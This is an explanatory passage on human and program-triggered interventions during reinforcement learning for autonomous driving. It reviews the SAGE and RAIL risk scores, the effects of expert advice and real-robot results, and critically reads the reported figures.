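The approach worked on real helicopters. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, report that they used expert demonstrations to teach the helicopters very difficult manoeuvres quickly. One was the "chaos", which many pilots consider the hardest manoeuvre. The helicopter learned it from demonstrations of in-place flips, without seeing the chaos itself demonstrated. García and Fernández object that the teacher's ability heavily limits this kind of learning. Their objection is fair for simple copying, but less so when the program can compute a new manoeuvre from a model.

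### A person in the driving seat

In 2018, Kendall and colleagues trained a full-size car without demonstrations, so it explored from scratch with a safety driver as the fallback. In their best result, a neural network first compressed the camera images, and the car learned to follow its lane in 11 attempts, which took about 15 minutes and covered 195 metres. It then drove the 250-metre road without an intervention. Without the compression, the car needed 35 attempts, 37 minutes and 299 metres, and the driver still had to intervene once in the test.

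The experiment is important because a full-size car explored on a real road. The task itself, keeping the car in its lane on one short road, was not hard even in 2018, since engineers could program it directly. The car had no estimate of risk, and its safety depended on the driver's judgement and reaction time. Relying on the driver becomes much less reliable at ordinary traffic speeds, because a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in one second.

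Human supervisors can also intervene too early. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* points out that people may interrupt an action that would have corrected the problem, because they cannot fully see what the agent intends. Several systems from 2026 therefore let a program decide when the expert should act.

### When estimated risk triggers a takeover

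Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, call their system SAGE, or SAGE-RL. It uses several neural networks to predict what will happen after an action and calculates a risk score, which they call "fear":

F = βc + (1 − β)u

Here c is the predicted probability of a safety violation, u is the uncertainty of the prediction, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on c. If F rises above a threshold, an expert takes control for a short time. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy.

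The threshold depends on how wrong the networks' recent predictions were. Suppose β = 0.5, c = 0.2 and u = 0.6, so F = 0.4, and the threshold can vary between 0.3 and 0.7. In familiar surroundings, the threshold is near 0.7 and the agent keeps control. Where the networks' recent predictions have been poor, the threshold drops towards 0.3 and the expert takes over, even though F is still 0.4.

Hu and colleagues describe u as a measure of the agent's ignorance, but their formula averages the spread that each network predicts and leaves out the differences between the networks. So u would be low whenever each network predicts a narrow spread, even if their predictions were far apart. The moving threshold partly makes up for this, but only after the predictions have turned out wrong.

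SAGE also includes the score in the objective as a penalty, with a multiplier like those in constrained reinforcement learning. The penalty gradually teaches the agent to prefer other actions, while the trigger replaces a dangerous action before the car carries it out. The trigger can therefore help before the agent has learned anything from the penalty. But if the score is too low at one moment, the car can crash, and if it is too high, it wastes the expert's time.

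Hu and colleagues tested SAGE on recorded traffic scenes that they had altered to make other vehicles drive more dangerously, for example by cutting in. On 100 scenes not used in training, the finished policy collided in 13.2%, compared with 43.8% for SAC, the algorithm SAGE is built on.

The expert in this test was a policy that had learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. In another simulated test, the car switched to an unfamiliar route after 1,000 runs. SAGE's success rate fell less than those of the other methods and recovered faster, and the expert took over more often at first and less often later. But that expert had already done the dangerous exploration when it trained on the new route, which is acceptable in a simulator but would prevent no harm on a real road.

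### Fewer steps and fewer accidents

In January 2026, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, presented RAIL, in which a program first corrects a risky action and a person can still overrule it. The program combines three warnings: the car isn't following its planned curve, a collision is close, or the laser scanner's readings look abnormal. Each warning r lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight w, and the risk score is

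1 − (1 − w₁r₁)(1 − w₂r₂)(1 − w₃r₃)

The weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the program intervenes when the score exceeds 0.3. Three warnings of 0.5 give a score of 0.42, which is enough. The highest possible scanner warning gives only 0.3, so it can't trigger the correction by itself.

Above the threshold, the program mixes the agent's action with a safer one, such as braking or a lower speed. The safer action gets more weight as the risk rises. For example, if the agent chooses an acceleration of 0.6, the safer action is −0.4 and the two have equal weight, the car receives 0.1. RAIL's agent also trains more often on recorded steps with a high risk score or a human takeover.

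In the MetaDrive simulator, RAIL had an average of 29 safety violations during training, compared with 2,780 for SAC. RAIL's finished policy succeeded on 85% of runs and SAC's on 83%. But RAIL trained for only 30,000 steps and SAC for a million. Per 1,000 steps, RAIL had 0.97 violations and SAC had 2.78, so most of the 96-fold reduction came from the shorter training. Shorter training still matters for a real car, because someone would have to watch throughout. At ten steps a second, 30,000 steps take 50 minutes and a million take almost 28 hours.

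RAIL's risk score added little during training. Two earlier methods that also used human guidance had 29.8 and 30.1 violations in the same number of steps, and the variation between runs was about ten. The evidence for involving a person is stronger than the evidence for this particular trigger.

### Too much help

An agent can come to rely too much on its fallback. When Wasif and colleagues removed RAIL's penalty for using the safer actions, the car used them too often. Its average speed fell from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h, and its success rate dropped from 85% to 74%.

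*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, published in May 2026, measures the effect of the amount of help more directly. In simulation, an agent learned to drive a car across junctions without traffic lights. It followed the advice of the simulator's rule-based driver when its predictions were unusually uncertain compared with recent steps, whether because of chance or its own lack of knowledge. The rule-based driver then drove for five steps, so that the agent saw more of a complete manoeuvre, and the agent had to drive by itself for the next five.

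The table shows how often the finished policy crossed successfully without an expert, for different limits on the share of training when the agent could receive advice.

| Advice allowed | Success, traffic density 0.75 | Success, traffic density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| 25% of training | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| 50% of training | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| 75% of training | 64.2% | 47.1% |

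The car did worse with too much advice than with none. Ending the expert's turn early, once the agent's own action looked better, raised success at the 75% limit to 72.1% and 59.3%. Each result comes from only three training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

These rules are better suited to teaching the agent than to protecting it. Because the threshold rises and falls with recent uncertainty, an agent uncertain everywhere receives advice only in its most uncertain moments. The five steps without advice apply even when danger is increasing, whereas a fallback meant to prevent crashes would have to remain available.

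### Human corrections on a real robot

Hu and colleagues also tested SAGE indoors on a wheeled robot that navigated with a laser scanner and drove at less than half a metre per second. In two of the four tasks the obstacles stood still, and in the other two a second vehicle crossed or cut into the robot's path. They compared SAGE with three other methods. HG-DAgger learns by imitating human corrections, Multi-Hug RL learns from both human corrections and a reward, and TEB is a conventional planner that doesn't learn.

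| Method | Successes, fixed obstacles | Successes, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| TEB | 40 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| SAC | 25 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| HG-DAgger | 37 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Multi-Hug RL | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| SAGE | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The methods that used human corrections did much better than SAC, and SAGE did better still. Eighty successes in a row are good evidence for a small robot, but a robot that failed on 3.7% of runs would still have a 5% chance of succeeding 80 times in a row. The runs tested the finished policies, and Hu and colleagues don't report how many collisions or takeovers occurred while the real robot was learning, so the table doesn't show how much harm the trigger prevented.

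The robot did learn something that its expert had not shown it. When the other vehicle cut in, the expert usually stopped abruptly. Over nine rounds of driving and further training, the robot learned to pass behind the vehicle instead. SAGE allows this because it doesn't imitate all of the expert's actions equally. It weights each one by

exp(Q(expert's action) − Q(agent's action))

where Q is the estimated value. An expert action that looks better by one point has a weight of 2.7, and one that looks worse by one point has a weight of 0.37. The agent can therefore move away from the expert's habits, but only as far as its value estimates are right. If they are wrong, the robot may stop copying an expert who was being careful for a good reason.

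Hu and colleagues acknowledge that supervision is costly and that takeovers may make the agent overcautious early on. They also warn that damaged sensors or very unusual situations can distort the risk score, so that the expert takes over too late or unnecessarily.
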